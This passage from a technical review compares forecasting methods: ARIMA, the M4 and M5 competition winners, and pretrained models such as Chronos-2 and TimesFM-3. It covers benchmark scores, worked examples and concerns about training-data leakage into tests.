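The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) tested pooled regression on M4 separately and found weaker results. On the monthly series its sMAPE was 13.7%, against 13.1% for ARIMA, although on the yearly series it did better, with 14.5% against 16.0%. Montero-Manso and Hyndman used MASE and dropped series that were too short for their longest windows, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also tried every window length on the test data itself, which a firm choosing a window can't do. Pooled linear regression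 takes little computation and is therefore a serious rival to ARIMA on monthly data, but it doesn't reliably beat it.

### M4: a hybrid wins

M4 asked for forecasts of 100,000 series. The organisers ranked the entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), which compares a method's sMAPE and MASE with those of the Naive 2 benchmark:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right)$$

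A score below 1 beats Naive 2. The organisers' tougher benchmark, Comb, averages the forecasts of three simple methods.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report in *The M4 Competition: Results, findings, conclusion and way forward* (2018) that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat Comb, and only one beat Naive 2. Yet the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined smoothing with a neural network and had an sMAPE close to 10% lower than Comb's. That was about twice the average lead of 4.5% that Makridakis and Petropoulos report for the sixteen methods that beat Comb.

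Smyl's model first applies exponential smoothing to each series to estimate its level, ℓ, and its seasonal factors, *s*:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1} \qquad s_{t+m} = \gamma\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\gamma)\,s_t$$

Dividing recent sales by these estimates leaves a scaled, seasonally adjusted window, which goes into a recurrent network of the LSTM type. The network returns a growth factor, *g*, for each month ahead, and the model puts the level and season back:

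$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t \times s_{t+h} \times g_h$$

If the level is 100, the December factor is 1.3 and the network predicts growth of 5% by December, the forecast is 100 × 1.3 × 1.05 = 136.5. Each series has its own smoothing weights and starting seasonal factors, while all series of the same frequency share the network's weights. Training adjusts the series-specific values and the shared weights together to reduce the forecast error. Smyl then averaged the forecasts of several such networks.

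This division of labour suits short records. A product's own history shows how large its Christmas peak is but gives little evidence of whether its recent growth will last. Thousands of other series show how quickly growth usually fades. Bad trend forecasts had caused most of ARIMA's losses in the early competitions, so the pooled network probably helped most with trend.

The runner-up, by Montero-Manso, Hyndman and two colleagues, used machine learning only to choose weights for combining the forecasts of other methods. They held out the end of each series, forecast it with seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, and recorded the errors. They also described each series by features such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. They then trained boosted trees on all the series to choose, from a series' features, the weights that would give the smallest error. If the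 trees gave ARIMA a weight of 0.7 and smoothing 0.3 on a new series, and the two methods forecast 110 and 120, the combined forecast would be 113.

The learned weights brought only a small advantage. *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes an entry that took the median of the forecasts from four standard models, including automatic ARIMA. It came sixth, only slightly behind the runner-up. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so a single extreme forecast is left out. If ARIMA predicts that a fall in sales will continue and the other three models predict a recovery, ARIMA's forecast is not used.

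### Where ARIMA stood in M4

Automatic ARIMA was one of the standard methods against which the organisers compared the entries. *FFORMPP* (2019), a paper on choosing forecasting methods from the features of a series, gives these MASE scores on the M4 data:

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 winner | 2.98 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2.36 |
| M4 runner-up | 3.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 2.11 |
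| M4 third place | 3.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 2.16 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 3.40 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 2.55 |
| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | 3.44 | 1.16 | 0.95 | – |
| Theta | 3.37 | 1.24 | 0.97 | 2.64 |

The winner's error was 12% below ARIMA's on yearly series but only 5% below it on monthly ones. Yearly data have no seasonal pattern, so accuracy depends mostly on forecasting the trend. For a shop whose ARIMA forecasts miss by 14 units a month, a 5% improvement would reduce that error by 0.7 units. Among the three single methods, ARIMA was the best on monthly data.

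The median of four models shows the same contrast. Petropoulos and Svetunkov found that ARIMA's MASE was 10% higher than the median's on yearly series and 2% higher on monthly ones. The monthly gap was larger in sMAPE, at 4.6%.

ARIMA's rank among the simple methods depends on which series are tested and which measure is used. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares methods on M4 series that seem to have been harder than average, since the contest winner's sMAPE was 15.7% on them and 11.4% across the whole contest. On these series, the OWA was 0.858 for the winner, 0.902 for Theta, 0.914 for ARIMA and 0.916 for ETS.

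The choice of ARIMA software can matter about as much as the choice between ARIMA and the winning model. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) repeats part of M4 with Python tools and reports a monthly sMAPE of 13.8% for ARIMA, about 5% higher than the 13.1% in the Monash archive. Theta scored 13.0% in both, so a difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. A firm unhappy with its ARIMA forecasts could try another implementation before it buys a neural network.

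The leading M4 entries are still competitive. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3, a foundation model Google released in August 2026, on 1,000 of the M4 monthly series. TimesFM-3 performed about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh and worse than the best four.

### M5: boosted trees in retail

M4's series came from many unrelated sources and included no prices or promotions. M5's series all came from Walmart, which supplied more than five years of daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores across California, Texas and Wisconsin. The data also included prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with SNAP food benefits. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams took part on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

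Teams forecast 28 days of sales for each product in each store, which makes 30,490 series, many of them full of zeros. The organisers added these forecasts up into 12 levels, from single products in single stores to Walmart's total, for 42,840 series in all. They scored each one with a relative of MASE that squares the errors, so that a forecast of zero for a slow seller would gain no unfair advantage:

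$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

Within each level, series with higher dollar sales counted for more. The 12 levels counted equally.

Four of the five prize-winning teams used LightGBM's boosted trees. The winner was YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little experience of forecasting. His models learned from tables of this general kind (the rows are invented):

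| Item | Store | Price | SNAP day | Average daily sales, past four weeks | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Texas 1 | 10% below usual | Yes | 12 | 19 |
| Rice | California 2 | Usual | No | 15 | 15 |
| Pasta | Texas 1 | 10% below usual | Yes | 8 | ? |

A tree can split on whether the day is a SNAP day, then on whether the item is food, then on whether its price is below normal, and so learn how the three interact. It also learns from other products. If pasta has never been on sale, a local ARIMA model has no data from which to estimate the effect of a price cut, but a pooled model can use data from past price cuts on rice.

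Im trained separate models for each store, each product category within a store and each department within a store, 110 groups in all. He built two versions for every group, one that used its own earlier forecasts as inputs and one that didn't. In his tests the first version was more accurate on average but less stable, so he kept both. Each of the 220 models covered many products, and each final forecast averaged six of them.

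The other prize-winners combined the same components differently. Matthias Anderer, who came second, trained his trees on the calendar and prices but not on past sales, then adjusted their forecasts to agree with those of a neural network trained only on past sales at the higher levels. The third team averaged 43 neural networks. The fourth-placed entry used a separate model for each of the four weeks ahead, and the fifth used one model per department.

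### How large was the margin?

The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts. Im's error was 22.4% lower. All top 50 teams beat this benchmark by more than 14%, whereas the winners of M3 and M4 had beaten the benchmarks in those competitions by less than 10%.

Most teams did much worse than the winners. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the smoothing benchmark, and barely a third beat the seasonal naive forecast. Many probably made little effort, since most submitted only once. But another 257 teams produced forecasts that would have beaten the benchmark, then chose a different set as their final entry, probably because their own tests misled them. A retailer that builds a boosted-tree model therefore can't count on a 20% improvement, and needs careful tests on held-out data to know whether it has any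 improvement.

This table gives the scores of the winner and some of the benchmarks at three of the 12 levels, with the average over all 12:

| Method | Total sales | Each store | Each product in each store | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 winner | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Smoothing for each product and store | 0.426 | 0.580 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| ARIMA on total sales, with events and SNAP days | 0.374 | 0.638 | 0.912 | 0.691 |
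| ARIMA on total sales | 0.615 | 0.753 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.718 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| ARIMA for each product and store | 0.829 | 0.870 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Global neural network, past sales only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| Local neural network | 0.892 | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.977 |
| Local random forest | 0.960 | 1.026 | 0.940 | 1.010 |
| Global random forest, past sales only | 1.062 | 1.081 | 0.932 | 1.065 |

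The winner cut the error on total sales by more than half compared with smoothing, but by only 3% for single products in single stores, where daily sales are mostly noise that no model can forecast. Shops rely on these product forecasts to stock their shelves, but a 3% smaller error does not necessarily save them money.

The large gains weigh heavily in the average. Nine of the 12 levels make up three quarters of the score but contain only 154 series, all of them sums of the same sales over the same 28 days. The team that best forecast the total, which is a single series, came 28th overall. By average rank across all 42,840 series, Im's entry was 13th among the top 50 and Anderer's 47th. Both had concentrated on the expensive, fast-selling products that counted most in the score. That makes sense for a retailer, but it means the 22% figure describes Walmart's larger totals in one early summer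 better than it describes a typical product.

### What did ARIMA lack in M5?

The organisers tried ARIMA in three ways. The version fitted to every product in every store had an average score of 0.908, worse than repeating last week's sales. On total sales it scored 0.829, only slightly better than the 0.921 for single smoothing, which has no seasonal part. This is probably because the automatic procedure detected no clear weekly pattern in sparse product sales and chose non-seasonal models, so the pattern was missing when the organisers added up the forecasts.

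Fitting one ARIMA model to total sales and splitting the forecast among the products worked better. Adding two outside variables, the number of states that allowed SNAP purchases each day and a marker for special events, cut ARIMA's error on total sales by 39% and its average score by 13%. This version came close to the best smoothing benchmark, though the winner's average error was still 25% lower.

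The neural networks and random forests near the bottom of the table show that pooling isn't enough by itself. Without data on prices or events, the global network was only slightly better than the local one, and the global forest was worse than the local one. Makridakis and colleagues credit the winners' success partly to pooling, but the winning models also used outside variables, a loss function suited to many zeros, careful validation and averaging. The contest can't separate these effects. An ARIMA model with the full set of M5 prices and promotions would have been a fairer comparison for the boosted trees, but the benchmarks didn't include one.

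Makridakis and colleagues also conclude that all 50 leading entries used machine learning and that essentially all used pooling. They obtained descriptions of only 17 of the 50, so the claim about the rest is partly an inference. Still, LightGBM was already the basis of the winning entries in two earlier Kaggle contests, on grocery sales and restaurant visits, so the evidence for pooled trees on daily retail data with prices and events comes from more than one competition.

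### The call to retire ARIMA

After M4, the forecasting specialist Michael Gilliland argued that people should drop the belief that complex methods are no better than simple ones. Makridakis and Petropoulos report that he also said it was time for "the death knell for ARIMA models". He reasoned that forty years of comparisons had given little reason to prefer them. He was more cautious about the replacements in a post on the forecasting blog of the software company SAS, noting that the two best M4 methods took 6 and 32 days to run.

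The M4 results only weakly support dropping ARIMA altogether. The runner-up and the sixth-placed entry both used it as one component, and in the sixth-placed entry ARIMA was one of the two middle forecasts for about 45% of the monthly values. In M5, averaging ARIMA with smoothing for each product and store gave the best average rank of any benchmark, although this combination did worse than smoothing alone on the weighted score. Gilliland's argument is stronger against using ARIMA by itself for every series, which has never won one of these contests.

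Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, called M4 a huge success but saw differences between the contest and the forecasting problems that practitioners face. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) reports that only 25,121 of its 100,000 series belong to the "micro" category. Most of the others describe industries, whole economies, financial markets and populations. Commentators on M4 asked for related series with outside variables, and the organisers designed M5 partly in response.

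These data can understate or overstate the gain from pooling. A retailer with thousands of related products and a record of its prices can probably gain more from it than the M4 results suggest. A wholesaler with only twelve monthly series can learn almost nothing from M5. Makridakis and colleagues warn against applying the M5 results beyond retail sales. They also had no data on Walmart's costs, so they couldn't say how much the winner's accuracy would have been worth or whether that would have covered the cost of the extra computing.

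A firm with few series can also pool them with series from elsewhere. The proof by Montero-Manso and Hyndman doesn't require the series to come from the same firm, or even to resemble one another, so the wholesaler could add public series to its twelve and train one model on all of them. It could also use a model that someone else has already trained this way.

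## Have pretrained forecasting models overtaken seasonal ARIMA?

A foundation model can forecast a firm's sales from its sales history alone, because the developer has already trained the model on other data. Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025, is a useful example because it leads several public benchmarks and its developers have described in detail how it works.

### How Chronos-2 forecasts a new series

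As with other global models, the software first puts every series on a common scale. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, subtract the series' own average, μ, divide by its standard deviation, σ, and then compress the result:

$$\tilde{y}_t = \sinh^{-1}\left(\frac{y_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine acts like a logarithm on large values but also accepts zero and negative ones. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a month on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns a month of 130 sales into 1.5, which the inverse hyperbolic sine reduces to 1.19. A month of 300 sales becomes 10 and then 3.00. The outlier is now about 2.5 times the ordinary month's value, down from 6.7 times before the inverse hyperbolic sine was applied.

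The software then cuts the series into blocks of consecutive values called patches. If a patch held 16 months, a 48-month history would fill three. The software puts the months to be forecast into further patches, with zeros in place of the missing sales. Two extra rows record each month's position in time and whether its value is known. A small neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the main network can process.

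The main network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its central operation, attention, updates each patch's embedding with a weighted sum of information from all the patches:

$$h'_p = \sum_r a_{pr}\,v_r, \qquad a_{pr} = \frac{e^{\,q_p\cdot k_r}}{\sum_s e^{\,q_p\cdot k_s}}$$

The network computes *q*, *k* and *v* from the embeddings, using parameters fixed in training. The product of *q* and *k* measures how relevant patch *r* is to patch *p*. If three past patches score 2, 1 and 0, they receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Seasonal ARIMA also forecasts from a weighted sum of the past, but its software estimates the weights from one series and then keeps them fixed. A transformer computes new weights for every history it receives, without changing its parameters. According to *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), the model has 120 million parameters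 and is small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

The last layer gives 21 quantiles for each future month, from 1% to 99%. The 50% quantile, or median, serves as the point forecast, and the 10% and 90% quantiles enclose an 80% prediction interval. Training uses a loss that charges differently for errors on each side:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y} \\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if } y < \hat{y} \end{cases}$$

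For the 90% quantile, an actual value 10 units above the forecast adds 18 to the loss, while one 10 units below adds only 2. Training therefore pushes this forecast upwards until about 90% of outcomes fall below it. The quantiles don't have to follow a normal distribution, so the interval can extend further upwards than downwards, as the spread of sales often does.

### Prices and promotions without a regression

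To include promotions, the firm supplies them as a second series with a value for every past month and every future month it has already planned. Chronos-2 alternates between time attention, which works along one series, and group attention, which works across all the series in a group at the same point in time. If sales rose in past promotion months, the network can therefore raise the sales forecast for the next promotion month.

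An ARIMA regression would estimate the promotion effect as a coefficient, whereas Chronos-2 has to infer it from the history in a single pass. Real datasets with several related series are scarce, so its developers trained this ability on artificial data. They generated single series, some from random autoregressive and exponential smoothing processes, and linked them by random rules, including delayed effects such as advertising that raises sales weeks later. Group attention can also link similar products, which the developers expect to help most when some of the products have short histories.

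### The scores on fev-bench

The fullest public comparison with ARIMA comes from fev-bench. Shchur and colleagues built its 100 tasks from 96 public datasets in energy, retail, cloud computing, economics, health, transport and nature, and 46 of the tasks include covariates, meaning outside variables such as prices. They also offer a 20-task version for quicker tests. The table gives skill scores based on MASE, as percentages, and the median running time in seconds per 100 series:

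| Model | Skill, 100 tasks | Time | Skill, 20 tasks | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5 | 0.8 | 40.4 | 1.2 | Graphics processor |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2 | 1.9 | 32.3 | 5.2 | Graphics processor |
| TiRex | 30.0 | 0.2 | 31.4 | 0.4 | Graphics processor |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.7 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 95.6 | 16 processor cores |
| Median of four statistical models | 16.4 | 146.9 | 22.0 | 252.3 | 16 processor cores |
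| Automatic ARIMA | 11.6 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 95.1 | 16 processor cores |
| Automatic Theta | 11.0 | 3.3 | 14.8 | 5.1 | 16 processor cores |
| Automatic ETS | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 16 processor cores |

On the full benchmark, Chronos-2's typical error was 27% lower than ARIMA's (0.645 versus 0.884 of the seasonal naive forecast's error). On the 20 tasks, it was 24% lower. Both leads are much larger than the M4 winner's 5% lead over ARIMA on monthly data.

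The running times cover training and forecasting but were measured on different machines. The pretrained models used a single Nvidia A10G, a mid-range graphics processor, while ARIMA ran on an ordinary cloud server with 16 virtual cores. ARIMA took 79 times as long as Chronos-2 on the 20 tasks, but that ratio reflects hardware as well as method. It falls to 25 on the full benchmark, where a smaller share of tasks has the long, high-frequency series that slow down an ARIMA search.

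To save time, Shchur and colleagues also limited the statistical models, including ARIMA, to the latest 1,000 observations and to seasonal periods of at most 200, which rules out a daily cycle in five-minute data. ARIMA exceeded the six-hour limit on four tasks and received the seasonal naive score on those. This barely lowered its skill score, which would have been about 12% instead of 11.6% if ARIMA had done as well on those tasks as on the rest.

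Covariates account for part of Chronos-2's lead. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, its quantile skill score was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. Forecasting several related targets jointly helped much less, raising the score from 54.4% to 55.0%. A retailer that records its promotions can therefore expect more from Chronos-2 than a firm with only monthly totals.

The table doesn't include several newer models, such as TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, Toto 2.0 and Timer-3.5, so the best pretrained model's lead over ARIMA on this kind of data may have grown. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on a different way of testing such models, evaluates all four.

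### How much of this applies to monthly data?

Of the 100 tasks, 46 use hourly or more frequent data, while only eight are monthly and five quarterly. The 20-task version has no monthly or quarterly tasks, so its scores of 40.4% and 21.3% come from data that most sales forecasters never use. Three of the eight monthly tasks do resemble ordinary business records, with 54 to 58 months of sales or transactions from the Ecuadorian retailer Favorita and from Walmart's M5 data.

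Shchur and colleagues checked whether the mix of tasks drives the ranking by giving each frequency, or each domain, the same total weight. They report the results as quantile-based skill scores for a selection of models. ARIMA isn't among them, but the median of four statistical models, which includes ARIMA, is:

| Weighting | Chronos-2 | Median of four | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | 47.3 | 20.7 | 34% |
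| Every frequency equal | 44.1 | 23.2 | 27% |
| Every domain equal | 45.3 | 21.5 | 30% |

The ranking hardly changes, but the gap narrows, most of all when monthly, quarterly and yearly tasks count for more. The statistical median's win rate against other models also rises from 45.5% to 52.7% under equal frequency weights. Statistical models evidently do relatively better on less frequent data, but still worse than Chronos-2.

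GIFT-Eval, another public benchmark, has a similar mix. Of its 55 datasets, 13 are hourly and 15 are daily, but only five are monthly, one is quarterly and one is yearly. Chronos-2 beats or ties the other leading models on this benchmark.

Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, compared models on GIFT-Eval and also on a collection of about 105,000 series from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism contest. About 95% of that collection is monthly, quarterly or yearly. The GIFT-Eval figures below are multiples of the seasonal naive forecast's MASE, and the others are ordinary MASE:

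| Model | GIFT-Eval | Contest series |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.074 | 0.843 |
| Chronos-Base | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| TimesFM | 1.077 | 0.930 |
| N-BEATS, trained on simulated series | 0.849 | 0.869 |
| PatchTST, trained on simulated series | 0.837 | 0.877 |

On GIFT-Eval, ARIMA was 7% worse than repeating the last season, but on the contest series it had the lowest MASE of any model compared, 4% below Chronos-Base. Oreshkin and colleagues tested the first generation of Chronos and an early TimesFM, so a current model might have done better. But Ebrahim and colleagues found that even TimesFM-3 only matched the entries ranked fifth to seventh on M4's monthly series. The pretrained models' large leads on public benchmarks therefore don't carry over to ordinary monthly business and economic data.

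### Can a network beat ARIMA after training only on ARIMA's own patterns?

Oreshkin and colleagues trained the last two networks in that table entirely on artificial data. They wrote a program that generated about a billion series, mainly from seasonal ARIMA models with random orders and weights. The networks therefore could not have memorised any test data. The comparison is also relevant to why ARIMA sometimes does worse.

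Random weights usually produce useless series. With a single autoregressive weight of 1.1, a shock of 10 units grows to 98 units after two years, whereas with 0.9 it shrinks to less than 1. The program avoids explosions by choosing the factors of the autoregressive equation instead of its weights:

$$1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p = \prod_{i=1}^{p}(1-\lambda_iB), \qquad |\lambda_i|<1$$

Factors of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, multiply out to 1 − 1.4*B* + 0.45*B*², so the weights on the previous two values are 1.4 and −0.45. Shocks eventually die away as long as every factor is below 1 in size. The full program also combines pairs of series, for example to make a daily cycle whose strength varies over the week, and adds bursts of noise.

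Networks trained on these series clearly beat automatic ARIMA on GIFT-Eval and lost to it slightly on the contest series by MASE. The full program generates patterns that a seasonal ARIMA model can't represent, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the results come from the form of the model or from how software fits it. Oreshkin and colleagues therefore trained one N-BEATS network, a design built from stacked layers, on pure seasonal ARIMA series and reached the same conclusion. Another network, trained with only the paired cycles removed from the data, scored 0.913 on GIFT-Eval, still ahead of ARIMA's 1.074, and 0.941 on the contest series, well behind ARIMA's 0.843.

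The pure version had no examples of patterns from outside the ARIMA family, yet it forecast the varied GIFT-Eval data better than automatic ARIMA software. The family's limits therefore can't fully explain the software's poor results. Part of the cause is probably that the software chooses one model and estimates its weights from one noisy history.

A network trained on simulations doesn't make that choice. Training rewards the forecasts that do best on average over all the simulated models that could have produced a given history. With θ standing for a model's orders and weights, the ideal network would forecast from

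$$p(y_{T+1}\mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+1}\mid y_{1:T},\theta)\;p(\theta\mid y_{1:T})\,d\theta$$

which weights each model by how plausible the history makes it. Suppose two ARIMA models fit a shop's history equally well, and one forecasts 100 units and the other 120. If each is equally likely to be right, choosing one gives a squared error of either 0 or 400, for an average of 200. Forecasting 110 gives 100 every time. Combinations of models gain accuracy in much the same way.

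This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Oreshkin and colleagues leave open why their networks surpass ARIMA. Other possible reasons are that the trained network isn't restricted to linear forecasts and that ARIMA software has practical trouble with long seasonal periods. On the contest series, where fitting is easier, estimating a model for each series worked better than averaging over random models. Leaving noise bursts out of the simulations improved N-BEATS from 0.869 to 0.860 on the contest series but worsened it from 0.849 to 0.856 on GIFT-Eval.

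### Have the models already trained on the test data?

Real public data are scarce, and developers use the same collections for training and testing. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 published models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Lag-Llama and Timer, for instance, were trained on an Australian electricity demand dataset that was also used to test Chronos and TimesFM as zero-shot forecasters. Overlap is also hard to find, because one electricity dataset circulates under at least three names.

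Meyer and colleagues also warn of an indirect form of leakage. When a recession or pandemic hits many series at once, a model trained on some of them has information about the others. They cite an experiment in which researchers forecast metro ridership in Madrid without training on any metro data. The mean absolute error was 248 when the training series for buses, roads and trains extended into the test period, and 439 when those series stopped before it.

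Almost all the training data in Madrid resembled the test series, which made leakage easy, so Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of which were share indices. They used it to forecast the S&P 500 index in early 2020. In one version the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through the pandemic crash. Up to 1 May, the version trained on the crash had an average error of about 190 points, 12% lower than the other's 217, and it was more accurate in eight of ten runs. After that the two versions were equally accurate.

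The experiment shows that a few related series can leak useful information, but it covers one exceptional event and a network built for the experiment. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect in released models is largely unknown. They ask for new test data that are later than the training data of every model compared, but would let developers train on any data they like.

Indirect leakage also affects tests on a firm's own unpublished sales. No developer has trained on those figures, but a model trained on public data up to 2024 has been trained on data that reflect the pandemic and the inflation that followed. A test on the firm's sales from 2020 to 2023 could therefore overstate the model's accuracy. Automatic ARIMA doesn't have this advantage because it is fitted only to earlier months of the same series.

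### How benchmark developers have responded

Shchur and colleagues accept that leakage would undermine their benchmark, so they require contributors to declare every task whose data they trained on at the same frequency. They replace the model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no declared overlap. Developers therefore gain nothing from training on the benchmark, and disclosing overlap does little harm to their results. Chronos-2 has no declared overlap, TimesFM-2.5 has 10% and Moirai-2.0 has 28%.

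Shchur and colleagues also dropped the ten tasks with declared overlap for any model other than Moirai-2.0. The ranking stayed the same, and Chronos-2's quantile-based skill score fell only from 47.3% to 47.0%. This is reasonable evidence that declared overlap doesn't produce Chronos-2's lead, but the test doesn't rule out an effect from undeclared overlap, and the policy doesn't cover indirect leakage. They also treat hourly and daily versions of the same data as separate, which Meyer and colleagues reject because the two versions rise and fall together.

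Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public benchmark, because hidden test data would prevent researchers from studying where their models fail, and testing on future data means waiting months for results. These are fair points about developing models, but a firm choosing between finished models has less need to study their failures. Several of the benchmark's builders also helped develop Chronos-2 at Amazon, which is another reason to look for independent tests.

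Impermanent, a live benchmark described in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), requires every forecast to be made before the outcome exists. Its series are counts of activity on the software site GitHub, such as new issues and code changes, so they are only loosely related to sales.

### Tests with cleaner data

In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) assembled 73 datasets that, they say, no openly available foundation model had used in training. They compared 53 models, tuning the settings of those that needed it. On tasks with a single series and no covariates, TiRex ranked first, beating other models on MASE 75% of the time. The win rate was 67% for Chronos-2 and 42% for ARIMA, which ranked 36th. With covariates, ARIMA ranked 16th of 47, with a win rate of 57%, compared with 79% for Chronos-2.

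These win rates don't show the size of the errors, and new datasets can still overlap in time with the training data. The baselines are also doubtful. Theta ranked 52nd of 53, far below the seasonal naive forecast, although it is one of the most reliable simple methods in the M competitions. A poor implementation or unsuitable settings could explain that, and may have affected ARIMA too.

A stricter test appeared in September 2026. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, forecast seven groups of series from 1 January 2026 onwards. They describe all the pretrained models as released before that date. This isn't right for TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, although its documented training data end in November 2023. Chronos-2 clearly meets the condition. These are the MASE scores for some of the models:

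| Series | Seasonal naive | Automatic ARIMA | Theta | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 1.080 | 0.928 | 0.961 | 0.734 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.642 | 1.505 | 1.499 | 1.106 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.822 | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.359 | 1.191 | 1.280 | 1.043 | 1.069 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.142 | 1.024 | 1.120 | 0.895 | 0.901 |
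| Electricity, hourly | 1.443 | 1.183 | 1.045 | 1.155 | 1.157 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.502 | 2.448 | 2.390 | 2.418 |

Chronos-2 was more accurate than ARIMA in every group, by 12% to 27% in the first five. Memorised test values cannot explain any of this advantage. Theta was the most accurate method on electricity, but its lead over the top pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, there were no statistically significant differences between any of the methods, as expected for data close to a random walk.

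ARIMA was again at a disadvantage on the weekly and hourly data. For the weekly data, Moghadasi and Ghaderi set the seasonal period to 1 because a search with a period of 52 ran out of memory, so the model couldn't capture the yearly pattern. For the hourly data, they gave ARIMA a daily cycle but no weekly one. Neither problem affects the monthly page views, yet ARIMA did worse there than the seasonal naive forecast, and Chronos-2's error was 27% lower than ARIMA's. However, page views can jump tenfold when a film opens or a public figure dies, so they don't represent steady monthly sales well.

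The paper's title refers to a remaining advantage that TimesFM had from its training data, most of which was Wikipedia page views. To check whether this mattered, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against each other on each series. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos models on page views but only 0.09 places better on other series. The effect is modest, and Chronos-2 did equally well on the monthly page views. Still, a firm with unusual data should expect less from pretrained models than these figures suggest.

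Moghadasi and Ghaderi also checked the prediction intervals. On the monthly page views, 80% intervals contained the outcome 70% of the time for Chronos-2 and 91% for ARIMA. ARIMA's intervals were too narrow on weather (72%) and electricity (74%), which contradicts their conclusion that pretrained models' intervals are too narrow and classical models' too wide in every domain. ARIMA's wide intervals on the monthly page views also hurt its score on a measure that penalises both misses and needless width, where Chronos-2's loss was 36% lower. A shop that sets its safety stock from Chronos-2 may need to widen the intervals, but it would start from better quantiles than ARIMA's.

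All the methods ran on the same type of Apple hardware, so their timings are easier to compare than those from fev-bench. The median time per series was 3.8 seconds for ARIMA and 0.02 seconds for Chronos-2. An ARIMA search took 5 times as long as a typical pretrained model on the weekly series and 2,689 times as long on the hourly weather data.

The pretrained models compared less favourably on later monthly data. Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540 against 0.556 for TiRex and 0.607 for TimesFM-3, though the differences weren't statistically significant. These series mostly follow strong trends, and the test used a single forecast date.

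Wang and Zhang reached the opposite conclusion on monthly American farm prices. The five foundation models they tested took the top five places among 17 methods, and a naive forecast came sixth, ahead of ARIMA. But the prices run from 1997 to 2025, so most of the test periods came before the models' release, and farm prices move with many other published prices. The conflict could come from leakage, meaning that the models had trained on the test data or on related series, or from the difference between farm prices and economic indicators. There are still too few clean tests on monthly data to tell which.

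### Hyndman's criteria

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Rob Hyndman (2026), who co-wrote the best-known automatic ARIMA software, doesn't think anyone has shown that foundation models improve accuracy in general. He does regard them as a real change in how organisations produce forecasts, since a firm no longer has to build and maintain a model for every series.

He mainly asks for a strong statistical baseline, including combinations where earlier studies found that they work well. He cites a 2024 review by Christoph Bergmeir, which found that papers on foundation models often implement their baselines badly, choose them selectively or omit them. By this standard fev-bench does fairly well, because it includes the median of four statistical models, a combination that came sixth in M4. The median's skill score is only about a fifth of the way from ARIMA's to Chronos-2's,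 so a weak baseline doesn't explain Chronos-2's lead. The limits on history and seasonal period are still a handicap on the most frequently sampled data.

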